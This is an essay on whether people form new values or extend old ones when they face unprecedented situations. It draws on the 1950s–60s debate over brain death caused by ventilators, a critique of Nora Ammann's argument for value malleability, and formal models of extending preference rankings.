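# How people form values in situations they have never faced before

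## What it is to face a situation without a value for it

People judge new cases by standards they already hold, such as honesty, loyalty or the protection of life. This usually works well enough because most new cases resemble old ones. But sometimes a person meets a case so unlike any earlier one that they have no view of what matters in it, and they have to reach one anyway. Philosophers, decision theorists and psychologists disagree about whether the person then only works out what their old values already implied, or comes to value something new and might as easily have come to value something else.

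Mechanical ventilators put much of the medical profession in this position in the 1950s, and the doctors recorded their confusion in unusual detail.

### The patient on the ventilator

Before ventilators, a person's heart, lungs and brain failed at nearly the same time. If breathing and heartbeat stopped, the brain died within minutes, and if the brain failed first, breathing stopped and then the heart did too. Doctors could therefore use the heartbeat as their test of death without deciding which of the three organs mattered. Even *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (Beecher, Adams, Barger and colleagues, 1968), in which Harvard doctors proposed a different test, granted that the old one had been "sufficiently accurate" in its day.

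Several inventions followed, which De Georgia (2014) dates in *History of brain death as death*. In 1947 Claude Beck performed the first successful defibrillation of a human heart. In 1950 Bower and Bennett developed positive-pressure ventilation, which pushes air into the lungs, and the first mass-produced ventilator appeared in 1955. These machines let doctors interrupt what *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination* calls the natural progression from brain arrest to cardiac arrest, so a patient's heart could keep beating after their brain had permanently stopped working.

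In 1954 Robert Schwab, a neurologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, examined a patient who had suffered a massive brain haemorrhage. The patient had no reflexes, could not breathe unaided, and showed no sign of electrical activity in the brain on an electroencephalogram (EEG), but the heart was still beating. Schwab later put the question as "Is this patient alive or dead?" He and his colleagues decided that the patient was dead and turned off the respirator. Others had more trouble. The neurologist C. Miller Fisher said of comatose patients in 1955 that "we had no language to describe them or rate them or anything". Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, take the remark as a sign of how little doctors had to go on.

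Some doctors took the problem to the Pope. Bruno Haid, head of anaesthesia at the university surgical clinic in Innsbruck, asked whether doctors must use the respirator even in hopeless cases, whether they may remove it, and whether a patient whose blood circulated only because of the machine was already dead. He described families who pressed the doctor to remove it so that a "virtually dead" patient could die in peace. Pius XII (1957), in *Discurso del Santo Padre Pío XII sobre tres cuestiones de moral médica*, answered the first two questions with some confidence. He said that people are obliged to use only ordinary means to preserve life, those that place no extraordinary burden on anyone, so a doctor may withhold or remove the machine. He declined to rule on the third question. He said that no religious or moral principle yields the answer in a particular case and that doctors must define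 death, though general considerations allow one to believe that life continues while the vital functions persist, even with artificial help. Two American newspapers then drew opposite conclusions from his address, one reporting that doctors had the right to do everything possible to keep such a patient alive and the other that they might withdraw the machine.

The courts had no such doubts. In 1958 the Supreme Court of Arkansas heard a petition about a husband and wife who had been in a car accident. The husband died at the scene, and the wife lay in a coma for 17 days. The petitioner argued that because both had lost their "power to will" at the same instant, both had died at that instant. The court rejected this argument, observing that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead." A year later the French physicians Mollaret and Goulon described the condition that Schwab had seen and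 named it *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma. Their patients' hearts all stopped within days, but the two physicians still hesitated to call the condition death.

In September 1967 Henry Beecher, who chaired anaesthesiology at Massachusetts General, wrote to the dean of Harvard Medical School about the "hopelessly unconscious patient". On 3 December Christiaan Barnard transplanted a human heart in South Africa, which made the status of these patients even more pressing. In January 1968 the dean convened a committee of thirteen, mostly physicians, with a lawyer, a historian and an ethicist among them. The committee published its report on 5 August.

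The committee proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. The patient must not respond to any stimulus, including intense pain, must not move or show reflexes, and must not try to breathe when a doctor turns the respirator off for three minutes. A flat EEG helps confirm the diagnosis. Doctors must first rule out a very low body temperature and sedative drugs, either of which can mimic this state, and must repeat the tests at least 24 hours later. Beecher and colleagues specified that the doctor should declare the patient dead before switching off the respirator, because otherwise, under the law at the time, the doctor would be switching it off on a living person.

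In private, the members were less sure than this sounds. Even Schwab urged Beecher not to attempt to redefine death. Joseph Murray, a transplant surgeon, went through a draft replacing "irreversible coma" with "death". The printed text describes a permanently nonfunctioning brain as "for all practical purposes dead", which De Georgia reads as a hedge. The criterion spread anyway, and *Death pluralism* counts at least 83 countries that now have protocols for determining death by the state of the brain. Yet fifty years later, the Harvard ethicist Robert Truog told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that the step from permanent unconsciousness to death is not entirely intuitive.

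Before 1968, doctors and families had no settled answer to whether such a patient was dead, whether removing the ventilator would be killing, who should decide on its removal, or whether surgeons could take the organs. In *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty*, Nickel (2020) adds the question of whether it was appropriate for the family to mourn yet.

### What the doctors had and what they lacked

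Schwab and his colleagues brought several values to the bedside. A *value* is a standard that a person applies across cases to judge what is good, bad or important. Physicians in New York swore to do everything in their power for the benefit of the sick, which they understood to mean preserving life.

They lacked an *evaluative stance*, an attitude for or against a particular thing, act or state of affairs. A doctor in 1954 would have had a firm stance, based directly on the value of preserving life, against switching off the respirator of a polio patient who was likely to recover. The same value did not give doctors as clear a stance on the patient with the haemorrhage, because it was unclear whether there was a life to preserve.

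Doctors are *bounded agents*, meaning they have limited knowledge and thinking power and cannot represent every possible situation in advance. A physician in 1920 had no reason to form a view about a body with a beating heart and a dead brain, or about thousands of other combinations that never occurred. In *1. Premise one*, Nora Ammann (2023) starts from this limitation to argue that people's values must sometimes change. A bounded agent is in a *novel situation* when they meet a kind of situation they have never considered and have no evaluative stance towards.

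Under this definition, novelty is relative to the agent. The patient who was novel to Schwab would not be novel to a trainee today, who has a protocol to follow. New details alone do not make a situation novel. A surgeon setting an unusual fracture for the first time may lack skill, but she knows she wants the bone to heal.

### Four conditions that resemble a missing value

To an observer, someone in a novel situation just looks unsure what to do. People can be unsure for many other reasons, and several of them applied in the case of the ventilator.

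The simplest kind of doubt is ignorance of fact. Suppose a doctor finds a patient in deep coma and does not know whether he has swallowed barbiturates. She knows what she would do in either case, so a blood test would end her difficulty. Such doubts were serious. When the US National Institutes of Health studied 187 patients with coma, no breathing and a flat EEG in 1977, 185 of them died, and both survivors had drug intoxication. But better facts did not solve the main problem. By 1968 Schwab had reported on 90 patients who met his criteria, none of whom survived, and that same year he was advising Beecher to leave the definition of death alone. He knew that these patients would die, but he did not know, or no longer felt able to say, whether they were already dead.

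American courts treated "is this patient dead?" as a question of fact and called doctors as witnesses to settle it. Yet in Schwab's 1954 case there was nothing left to measure. Nickel and colleagues hold that factual and moral uncertainty are hard to separate here, because calling a body "dead" both describes it and implies how people should behave towards it. This seems right, and it means that the test "would more facts help?" gives a less clear answer in the ventilator case than in the barbiturates case.

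A person may also be uncertain what they value. Ammann gives the example of Fin, who is unsure what stance he endorses on the moral status of animals. *Value uncertainty and value instability in decision-making*, by Hermerén, Brinck and colleagues, defines value uncertainty more strictly, as having a set of values but being unable to decide, at a given time, how to rank them or how far apart they are. A daughter at the bedside might have been in this state if she had always cared about her father's dignity and about keeping him with her, but had never known which she cared about more. Fisher, by contrast, complained that he had no terms in which to rate his patients at all. The doctors were not hesitating between moral theories either, which is what philosophers often mean by "moral uncertainty". Nickel and colleagues found no appeal to such theories in the brain-death debate, where people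 argued about how to classify the patient.

Sometimes a person knows what they value, but their values conflict. Hermerén and colleagues cite intensive care for premature infants, where saving a life can conflict with sparing the child harm. As Nickel points out, a person facing such a dilemma may understand both demands fully and be unsure only how to reconcile them. The ventilator created similar conflicts. The Harvard committee mentioned the burden on families and on patients waiting for occupied beds, and Murray wrote to Beecher about people in every Boston hospital who needed a kidney. But values conflict only when both apply to the case, so the duty to preserve life competes with the need for a bed only if the patient in the bed is alive.

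*What is conceptual disruption?* (Marchiori and Scharp, 2024) describes the ventilator case as a conflict between concepts. On this account, people had held both that someone who does not breathe unaided is dead and that someone whose heart beats is alive, and the ventilator produced patients who met both conditions. Other philosophers have called the same episode a gap, since people had to invent the concept of brain death to deal with it. The difference matters less for the question of values than it might seem. As long as the two tests always agreed, nobody had a reason to rank one above the other. People could therefore have conflicting tests and still have no stance on a patient who was dead by one test and alive by the other, and the conflict may even explain why they had none.

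Underspecification is the hardest of the four to keep separate. An agent's value is underspecified when it leaves open what it requires in some cases. Ammann's example is Clara, who takes honesty to mean not knowingly saying false things, and later has to decide whether it also forbids misleading people with true statements. She can name the value she needs to make more precise. The doctors could too, up to a point. They had sworn to act for the benefit of the sick, but the oath left open whether a machine benefits someone who will never wake. Much of the moral difficulty at the bedside was of this kind, so it is an overstatement to say that the doctors had no relevant values.

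The use of the organs is the better candidate for a missing value. Doctors had rules for corpses and rules for living patients, but had devised neither set for donors whose hearts were still beating. Nickel observes that a relative could be unsure whether to permit the transplant without recognising a conflict between two valid norms. The relative might also be unable to name any standard that could be refined to give the answer. If a value as thin as "respect for the body" counts as an existing value that only needed refining, it is hard to imagine a situation for which anyone would lack one. The difference between an underspecified value and a missing one is probably a matter of degree. A missing stance is a clearer phenomenon than a missing value.

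### Absent or only hidden

A person may have a stance they cannot report, since people discover on reflection that they minded something all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences distinguishes two kinds of gap in a person's preferences. Some are *uniquely resolvable*, meaning that a complete ranking lies behind the apparent gap and the person can find it by observation, introspection or inference, as with a hidden stance. Others are *multiply resolvable*, meaning that they could be filled in several ways and it is undetermined which one will result, as when the person has no stance.

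Ammann proposes a matching test, which is whether the person could have taken a different path. If the outcome was inevitable, the person may have already held a *latent value*, one not yet visible in thought or conduct, that merely unfolded. Nobody can rerun a life to check, so the evidence has to be indirect.

In the ventilator case, the evidence mostly suggests that people had no value for the situation. Doctors with the same training looked at the same signs and came to different conclusions, as Schwab did in 1954 and Mollaret and Goulon in 1959. National bodies also disagreed. After 1976 British doctors judged death by the brainstem alone, so a patient with some remaining electrical activity in the cortex could be dead in the United Kingdom and alive in the United States. We would expect such disagreement if the older values allowed several answers, but it doesn't prove that they did,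 because different people may have had different hidden stances. Evidence from a single person would be better. Schwab called these ventilator patients dead in 1954 and again in 1963, then said in 1968 that for the moment death had to mean the end of the heartbeat. But he also said that lawyers and the public would have to accept any new definition, so he may have been cautious rather than undecided.

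The petitioner in Arkansas, however, had already argued, and perhaps believed, that a person dies when the power to will is gone. Anyone who sincerely believed this before ventilators arrived had little left to decide afterwards. Many doctors and relatives probably had no existing view and some probably did, but the record seldom shows who had one.

For those who had none, two questions remain. We can ask what they reasoned from to form a value, and whether forming it changed their values. The second answer depends on what counts as a change of values. In *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, Nickel (2025) counts adopting new values in a highly novel context as a change, even if people give up none of their old ones. A surgeon who had no view in 1950 about taking a beating heart from a donor, and who approved of it by 1970, could have changed values in this sense without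 abandoning any. Nickel and colleagues also quote a description of the episode in which the rule against taking organs from the living stayed exactly as it was while the definition of death altered drastically. That description suggests that the doctors kept all their values and applied one of them to more bodies.

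## The argument that new situations force values to change

If the doctors of the 1960s kept all their values and only applied one of them to more bodies, then meeting a new kind of patient did not change what they valued. Ammann thinks people cannot deal with every new situation in this way. In her view, anyone with a limited mind who lives in an open-ended world has to change their values from time to time. She calls the general claim that people's values can change over a lifetime, and typically do, *value malleability*. If she could give only one argument for it, she would give this one:

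1. People are bounded agents, so they do not have a complete representation of the world.
2. They therefore sometimes meet novel situations, towards which they have no evaluative stance.
3. Taking a stance towards such a situation is a change of values.
4. People who function in such a world must therefore sometimes change their values.

Ammann developed the argument to support a claim about AI. In the abstract of *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, she argues that AI systems can increasingly affect how people's values change, and that the designers of these systems must therefore ask which of these effects are legitimate. But the argument is about people, and whether it is correct doesn't depend on AI.

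She starts from the claim, which is hard to dispute, that nobody ever has a complete representation, which would be something like a list of every way the world could turn out to be. Her examples of situations that people had not considered come mostly from technology. Modern contraception removed limits that natural methods had set, and people went on to rethink the role of women, sex and marriage. Spacesuits let people leave the atmosphere, which raised the question of whether humanity should spend money on space that it could spend on education or health care. Artificial wombs, if anyone builds them, will affect what people think about gender and parenthood.

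How often any one person meets something this new is less certain. In *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, a later dialogue with an interlocutor called Mateusz, Ammann grants that some people may reach a picture of the world that they never have to revise before they die. The picture need not be complete or correct, only good enough for whatever they will still encounter. She treats the number of upheavals that await someone past 25, 50 or 75 as an empirical question, along with whether people in the eighteenth century went through fewer than people do now. She bets that such upheavals are frequent. That seems likely, but it makes the "must" in her conclusion depend on how eventful a life is. For example, the values of a farmer whose old age resembles his grandfather's may not have changed since childhood.

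The questionable step in the argument is the one from taking a new stance to changing one's values. People constantly take new stances. A doctor who meets a patient with pneumonia forms the view that this patient should have antibiotics, and nobody would say that her values had changed. Ammann thinks the doctor's values do change when the situation is of a kind she has never considered. Whether that is right depends on what Ammann counts as a change.

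### Three kinds of change and two marks

Ammann distinguishes three kinds of value change. In *value replacement*, a person gives up an earlier value for a new one on the same issue. Anna, for example, eats meat until she changes her mind about the moral standing of animals and becomes a vegetarian. In *value development*, a person adopts a new value and keeps the old ones. Bob has long valued courage and comes to value compassion as well. In *value refinement*, a person comes to hold a more nuanced version of an existing value, as Clara does with honesty. Ammann does not insist that these kinds exclude one another or cover every case, and other writers classify value change differently.

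A person in a novel situation will mostly develop or refine their values, since they have no earlier value on the matter to replace. The surgeon who came to approve of taking beating hearts from donors seems to have done this. But refining one value sometimes reveals a conflict with another, and the person may then have to replace one of them.

Ammann also gives two marks of a genuine change. One is that the person's values as a whole differ substantively, and that the difference shows in how they reason and act. A difference in conduct alone is not enough, because someone who acts against their values at gunpoint still has those values. The other mark, which is also her test for latent values, is that the person's values could have developed differently. Clara might have come to care whether people are honest out of virtue or only out of duty. She might instead have worked out a view on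 white lies, or on how far people must go to avoid misleading others.

The argument depends heavily on what "could have" means. Ammann says that the person could have gone another way "in the relevant sense", and she concedes that this phrase leaves out a good deal of nuance. She asks readers to interpret it in a common-sense way, but it has at least two common-sense readings, and they give different results.

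If "Clara could have gone another way" means only that different experiences would have led her to a different view, it also covers cases in which a person's values stay the same. Suppose a man wants only to avoid causing pain. He reads in a book that lobsters feel none, so he boils them. If he had read a different book, he would have refused to, but he would have valued the same thing.

We can read Ammann's second mark strictly by asking whether a person with the same values and knowledge of the facts could have reached another stance without making a mistake. The man with the lobsters could not have, but Clara could, because neither her rule against saying false things nor any fact about misleading hints determines whether honesty forbids such hints. The strict reading is the better one because it separates a change of values from a change of information, which Ammann needs to do.

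### Whether the value was there all along

An opponent can accept every claim about limited minds and still deny that anyone's values change. Perhaps Clara cared about openness all along and only became aware of it when she had to decide. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, relies on a similar idea. Its coding rules distinguish users who take on inappropriate values from users whom the AI helps to discover values "they already held but hadn't fully examined".

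Ammann argues that if values never changed, children would already have every value they will hold as adults, which she finds wildly implausible. A child who cares about animals and wants to be a vet may come to care about the arts and want to be a violinist. Children also tend to have no view on whether to be a pacifist or an anarchist, or on whether they want to marry. Polling people at various ages, as a commenter on her essay suggested, would not settle the question, because people who believe in latent values also expect answers to differ between ages ten and forty. On their theory, the ten-year-old cannot yet see what she values.

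Ammann takes a harder case, a child inclined to judge any form of violence as atrocious. The child may grow into a pacifist, who believes that people must resist violence in every form, or into a defender of state force, who believes that the state's monopoly on force keeps the peace and so reduces violence overall. We do not know which. Ammann asks whether the uncertainty is only in the observer or also in the child.

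If the uncertainty is only in the observer, the child has a latent value that will develop in one particular way, and we cannot see which. Ammann answers that the theory of latent values then does not help us predict anything, because it does not tell us what the latent value is, yet it requires us to believe in something unobservable. She also finds it hard to imagine how anyone could justify treating a child's future values as already settled. If the uncertainty is in the child, experience could lead the child either way. The early aversion to violence makes some outcomes more likely but does not determine which one occurs, and the child's values must change on the way to any of them.

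This is a good reply to the theory, but the example is ambiguous, because the two adults might disagree only about facts. If both want as little violence as possible, and one believes that police and armies prevent more violence than they commit, evidence could in principle settle their dispute, and both would have the same value as the child. The example supports Ammann's point only if the pacifist refuses violence even where he admits that it would prevent more. The adults then have different values, because one rules out violence entirely and the other wants to minimise it. A child who simply hates violence has not chosen between these values, and it is hard to believe that every such child secretly holds one or the other.

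Ammann's technological examples need the same care. Some people who stopped disapproving of sex before marriage may have disapproved only because it produced children whom nobody could support. Once contraception made that unlikely, they could change their stance without changing their value. Ammann also says that nobody can conclusively predict how artificial wombs will affect people's values, but this describes the observer's uncertainty, which by her own account is compatible with latent values.

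### What a general value can cover

Ammann's further reply concerns novel situations in particular. She says an opponent could refute her only by holding that people already had, in latent form, every value they would ever adopt. Those people's model of the world would then have to contain everything they will ever take a stance on, and a bounded agent's model plainly does not.

But a value can cover cases that the person who holds it has never imagined. Suppose a biologist discovers a deep-sea animal unlike anything anyone had imagined, and shows that it feels pain. A man who believes that pain is bad had no stance on this animal before, but he will oppose hurting it as soon as he learns of it, and he needs no new standard to do so. Similarly, a will that leaves everything "to my grandchildren" covers grandchildren who are not yet born.

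Ammann also puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. She defends two claims, that people's values change and that novelty makes them change. An opponent who denies that values ever change has to say that every value was latent. To resist the second claim, an opponent only has to describe a bounded agent that handles new situations with general values it already has. Ammann has other support for the first claim, including L. A. Paul's work on experiences that transform people and Agnes Callard's work on people who set out to acquire a value, but neither shows that a new situation has to change someone's values.

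Some values apply to new cases without describing them. The blogger tsvibt (2025), in *Ah Motiva 2*, discusses people who value parliamentary government. They want a parliament to decide on laws and budgets, including for things nobody has thought of yet, but valuing a parliament does not commit them to any particular law or budget. The value therefore gives them some guidance in any situation, and a limited mind can easily hold it.

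The example helps Ammann's opponent less than it first appears to. People who value parliaments know who should decide about artificial wombs, but not yet what the decision should be. The members first have to hear one another out, persuade and bargain. tsvibt points out that predicting the parliament's preferences might require simulating its proceedings. A person could keep this one value for a lifetime and acquire many others through it. New situations can also threaten the value itself. If a new technology shifts power away from a parliament whose members do not understand it, other values will take over. On tsvibt's account, the value can therefore last only if the parliamentary process keeps absorbing new things and even new ways of thinking.

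General rules also fail to settle some new cases. Someone who is against pain can apply that rule to an animal only if he can tell whether it feels any. The duty to preserve life is very general, and doctors had little trouble applying it until the ventilator left them unsure whether there was a life to preserve. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a related argument about AI systems that engineers train on a fixed set of values. When millions of people use such systems to write, whether a human or a machine wrote a text becomes an ethical question, one that did not exist when the engineers encoded the value of honesty. On this account, the categories themselves change meaning, so collecting more preferences in the old vocabulary does not help.

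A general value therefore settles some new cases and leaves others open. In the cases it settles, Ammann's second mark counts against her argument. The man who learns of the deep-sea animal takes a stance he did not have before, and it may well show in what he does. But given his value and the facts, he could not have taken a different stance without making a mistake. By Ammann's own definition, his value has merely unfolded, so taking a stance on something new is not always a change of values.

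Ammann could answer that the animal was not *genuinely* novel, because the man already had a value that covered it. But then people's limited knowledge no longer shows that they meet genuinely novel situations, because they can already have a value that covers something they failed to imagine.

### Whether only shallow values change

Another opponent accepts that some values change but denies that fundamental ones do. For example, someone who likes chocolate and believes there is some in a yellow box will want the box. If they learn that the box is empty, they will stop wanting it but still like chocolate as much as before. Ammann's other example is Garry, who aspires to value poetry and eventually does. The opponent says that Garry always fundamentally valued pleasure and has found a new way to get it.

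This view has support in decision theory. In the usual form of expected utility theory, a rational agent's beliefs respond to evidence but its preferences stay fixed. As Ammann notes, a real change of values then counts as undesirable or irrational, so if Garry was rational, poetry must have been a strategy. The economist Robin Hanson also treats an apparent value as a strategy in *Can We Change Values?*, a conversation with Callard on the podcast Minds Almost Meeting. When she mentions a love of buying dresses that conflicts with a wish for space in her bedroom, he answers that in standard decision theory we might call buying many clothes a strategy rather than a value.

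Ammann disputes the objection if it means that fundamental values never change and everything else is a means to them. She accepts it if "fundamental" only means "slow to change", and agrees that the wish not to be hungry is harder to change than a taste for particular foods. Callard makes a similar concession to Hanson, who suggests that people revise their values by comparing similar choices and removing inconsistencies. She replies that such change stays "pretty shallow", because people soon reach what they value more fundamentally and find the thought of changing it distasteful.

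She mainly objects that this claim is too easy to defend, because whatever changes, one can always name something more abstract that did not. The person wanted the yellow box for the chocolate, the chocolate because it is tasty, and tasty food for pleasure. Hanson tells Callard that he once pursued the usual markers of status and over the years came to care more about other kinds of success. That sounds like a change in something important, but an opponent can say that he wanted success all along. In the dialogue with Mateusz, Ammann traces this habit of looking for a more abstract value to people forgetting that they infer what someone values from what they choose, and then using the value to explain the choice.

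She adds that we can't predict anything from a value this abstract. Knowing that Garry seeks pleasure doesn't tell us whether he will get into jazz. She also worries about how talking in such abstract terms affects people. Garry's friend Harriet can describe in rich detail what she finds marvellous in poetry, or she can call it an effective strategy for seeking pleasure. Garry is unlikely to pick up a book if she does the latter. Here Ammann follows the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that people can't sensibly reason about the good without such richer terms.

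Some of these replies are stronger than others. Harriet's case shows that it would be a pity if people talked only about pleasure, but that isn't evidence that they want anything else. The lack of predictions is not decisive either, because a theory that everyone pursues pleasure could be true but uninformative. Ammann herself remarks to Mateusz that evolutionary theory is roughly true, although on its own it predicts very little about what a particular mouse's offspring will look like.

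The objection that the claim is too easy to defend is stronger, but it works only against opponents who pick the fundamental value after the fact. An opponent who names the value beforehand can be proved wrong. If the chocolate lover still wants the box after learning that it is empty, they did not want it only for the chocolate. Similarly, suppose Garry could have another pastime that he knows he would enjoy just as much, on the condition that he never read a poem again. If he minds, he now values poetry as more than a means to pleasure.

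A wish for pleasure also doesn't determine what Garry should have taken up. Poetry pleases him because he worked at it, and jazz might have pleased him as much if he had worked at that instead. Fixed fundamental values generally have this problem, because a value abstract enough to survive every change in a person's life is usually too abstract to determine which changes they go through.

### Where novelty does force a change

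Ammann can still make a more modest argument. People are bounded agents and sometimes meet situations on which they have no stance. In some of these situations, their existing values and the facts leave more than one stance open. Anyone who takes a stance there could have taken another without making a mistake, so their values change by Ammann's second mark. Novelty forces values to change only in situations of this kind.

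The added premise is about which questions people's values actually settle. We cannot infer it from the limits of their minds, so we have to look at cases. Clara's case supports it because she could have refined honesty in several ways, none of them mistaken. The ventilator case supports it less firmly because the doctors who disagreed may have had different hidden stances from the start.

Clara's case also suggests that novelty matters less than Ammann's argument implies. People have always misled one another with true statements, yet her value left the matter open. A value can also settle a new situation while leaving a familiar one open. New situations probably expose more gaps because people have had no reason to fill them, as with the two tests of death before the ventilator.

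The modest version is enough for Ammann's larger purpose, which is to establish that AI systems could push people's values in one direction or another. This requires only that those values could develop in more than one direction.

She can resist the retreat by appealing to the view she describes to Mateusz, that beliefs and values are the same type of thing, so every update to a belief also updates a value, though the change may be too small to show in behaviour. On this view, the man who learns about the deep-sea animal has changed his values after all, but so have the chocolate lover who finds the box empty and anyone who looks out of the window and sees rain. The view is also hard to reconcile with her earlier requirement that a genuine change be substantive and show in how a person reasons and acts. Many of these updates do not count if she keeps that requirement, and dropping it makes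 her conclusion true but much less interesting than it sounded.

Even where several answers are open, a person does not always have to pick one. Ammann says that real agents cannot choose whether to keep their values fixed. But they have some choice about which questions they face, and she herself wonders whether people work to avoid situations that would make them rethink their picture of the world. People can also act without taking a stance. Pius XII let doctors remove the ventilator without ruling on whether the patient was already dead. A young doctor could have followed that advice for years without deciding whether his patients were alive. Surgeons who wanted the organs did need an answer, but the Harvard committee proposed one, so most doctors never had to work it out for themselves.

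## Telling the extension of a value from a change of value

Nickel would say that the surgeon who came to approve of taking beating hearts had changed his values. Someone else could say that he only extended the values he already had. The two might agree about everything the surgeon thought and did, so part of their dispute must be about what "change" and "extend" mean. We can define these words more precisely by comparing how a person ranks their options before and after dealing with a new situation.

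### Comparing the old ranking with the new one

One list records every pair of options a person has already considered in which they rank one above the other. A second list, made after the new situation, also includes the new options. The person has *extended* their ranking if the second list, restricted to the old options, is identical to the first. They have *revised* it if they have withdrawn or reversed any of the old comparisons. Someone who keeps all the old comparisons but ranks two old options for the first time has done neither, and has instead filled a gap in their ranking.

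*Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) describes a smoker who withdraws a preference and later reverses it. She prefers smoking to not smoking, but she also prefers a peaceful, healthy life to one in which her friends nag her. She believes that she cannot both smoke and have the peaceful life, and decides that the peaceful life matters more. She now prefers not to smoke if that gets her the peaceful life, but would still want the cigarette if she had lost that life anyway, so she has withdrawn her blanket preference for smoking. After some months without cigarettes she comes to dislike them, which reverses her original preference. Cadilhac and colleagues point out that she need not have learned anything new for this last change.

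People also drop or reverse preferences because they learn new facts, as the chocolate lover does after finding the box empty. Cadilhac and colleagues call a preference *extrinsic* if it depends on beliefs in this way, and *intrinsic* if the person does not base it on other considerations. We can learn about someone's values from a reversal only if the preference was intrinsic, or if no change in the person's beliefs explains the reversal.

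### Adding a belief and revising one

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson drew a similar distinction for beliefs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, they represent a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows logically from its members. In an *expansion*, the person adds a sentence, along with whatever now follows, and removes nothing. In a *revision*, the person adds a sentence and removes enough of the old ones to stay consistent. Revising by a sentence p means first giving up not-p, then adding p. A person who doesn't believe not-p has nothing to give up, so revising by p is the same as expanding by p.

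A man who believes that all pain is bad, and that the newly discovered deep-sea animal feels pain, already has the sentence "it is bad to hurt this animal" in his set, even if he has never thought of it. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore describes the set as what a person is committed to believing, which is more than they actually believe. A man with no commitment either way can add the sentence about the animal and keep everything else. A man who believes that nothing anyone does to a sea creature is bad has to give up that belief before he can add it. Clara had no commitment either way when she had to decide about misleading hints. Philosophers who disagree about whether a new stance is a change of values disagree mostly about cases like hers.

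How closely values resemble beliefs depends on what values are. In *Understanding value change*, van de Poel (2022) suggests that we might understand values as beliefs about what is good. A change of values would then be a change of beliefs, and new information or experience could justify it. If values are more like desires, the theory of belief is only a model for them, because people can want incompatible things without making a mistake. But anyone who ranks options still has to be somewhat consistent, because a circular ranking can't be used to choose among them.

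This requirement can force someone to revise even if each of their new stances looks harmless. Suppose a diner ranks fish above soup and then tries a stew. She likes the stew better than the fish, and the soup better than the stew. It follows that the soup is better than the fish, even though she hasn't compared those two again. She has to give something up, but it doesn't have to be her old preference. Some versions of the theory of belief allow what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *semi-revision*, in which a person accepts a new sentence only if it is worth more to them than the beliefs it contradicts. The diner could similarly decide that she had been wrong about the stew.

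### How many ways a ranking can grow

The diner's problem came from where she ranked the stew. She could have ranked it elsewhere and kept her old preference, and a theorem shows that this is always possible.

The theorem is about *strict partial orders*. In such an order nothing ranks above itself, and if x ranks above y and y above z, then x ranks above z. Some pairs may be unranked. Szpilrajn (1930), in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel*, proved that every strict partial order has a completion, meaning a ranking that covers every pair and keeps every comparison already in the order. If the number of options is finite, we can build a completion from the top down by repeatedly choosing an option that no other remaining option outranks. There is always such an option, because otherwise we could keep moving to a higher-ranked option until we returned to one we had already passed, and that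 option would rank above itself. The usual proof for infinite sets relies on the axiom of choice. Zeller and Stevens (2025), in *Order Extension and Szpilrajn’s Theorem*, give a computer-checked proof of a more general version that also covers rankings with ties.

People with consistent rankings therefore never have to give up a comparison just to rank something new. If they do give one up, they have another reason, such as a new fact, a new experience, or a rule they want all their choices to follow.

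But the theorem does not determine where the new option goes. Suppose someone ranks a above b and b above c, and then meets x. They can put x above a, between a and b, between b and c, or below c, so there are 4 possible rankings. If they also meet y, there are 5 places for it in each of these rankings, so there are 4 × 5 = 20 in total. Someone with ten ranked options who meets three new ones can choose among 13 × 12 × 11 = 1,716 rankings. All of these are extensions of the original ranking. If we allow ties, there are seven places for x alone, since it can also be exactly as good as a, b or c.

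An incomplete ranking can always be completed in more than one way. If it doesn't rank x against y, we can add either "x above y" or "y above x" without creating a cycle, then complete the ranking from there.

These numbers measure how much a person's *old comparisons* leave open, but the person may leave less open. Someone who has always secretly disliked x, for example, will find only one of the four places acceptable. The theorem is about orders, so we can't use it to tell a hidden stance from an absent one.

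### A choice between privacy and safety

Most people also have reasons for their rankings, and these rule out some of the possibilities. Suppose Ruth is choosing a security system for her block of flats and scores each system for privacy and for safety. An intercom scores 3 for privacy and 1 for safety, while a guard who questions visitors scores 1 for privacy and 2 for safety. If Ruth ranked one system above another only when it scored higher on both scales, she could not rank these two. *Partially Ordered Sets* defines the *dimension* of a partial order as the smallest number of scales needed to build it in this way, so Ruth's order has a dimension of at most two.

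To compare the intercom with the guard, Ruth has to decide how much each scale matters. Let privacy have a weight w between 0 and 1, and let safety have the remaining weight, 1 − w. The intercom then scores 3w + (1 − w) = 1 + 2w in total, and the guard scores w + 2(1 − w) = 2 − w. If Ruth prefers the intercom, then 1 + 2w > 2 − w, so we can infer only that w > 1/3.

Now a company offers two systems of a kind Ruth has never considered. One uses digital keys that leave no record of who enters, and scores (5,0). The other uses cameras that recognise faces on every floor, and scores (0,5). The totals are 5w and 5(1 − w), so Ruth should choose the keys if w > 1/2 and the cameras if w < 1/2. Her old preference for the intercom over the guard requires only that w > 1/3, so it allows either choice. If she chooses the keys, w is above 1/2, and if she chooses the cameras, w is between 1/3 and 1/2.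 She has extended her ranking in either case, because she still prefers the intercom to the guard.

The company also sells basic versions of the keys and the cameras, which score (4,0) and (0,1). Ruth has never seen these either, but her old preference already settles the choice between them. The basic cameras score higher only if 1 − w > 4w, so w would have to be below 1/5, and we know that it is above 1/3. Choosing the basic keys therefore follows from her old preference. She can insist on the basic cameras only by revising that preference, because the guard outscores the intercom at any weight below 1/5.

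However, she has to revise only if she keeps adding up the scores. She can consistently rank the intercom first, then the guard, then the basic cameras, and the basic keys last. Ruth might rank the systems this way because she rejects any system that scores zero for safety. She would have kept her old preference, so by our definition she would have extended her ranking. But if she used to add up the scores and now rejects some systems whatever they score for privacy, she judges security systems by a different standard from before. Our definition of extension doesn't capture this change, because it depends only on rankings.

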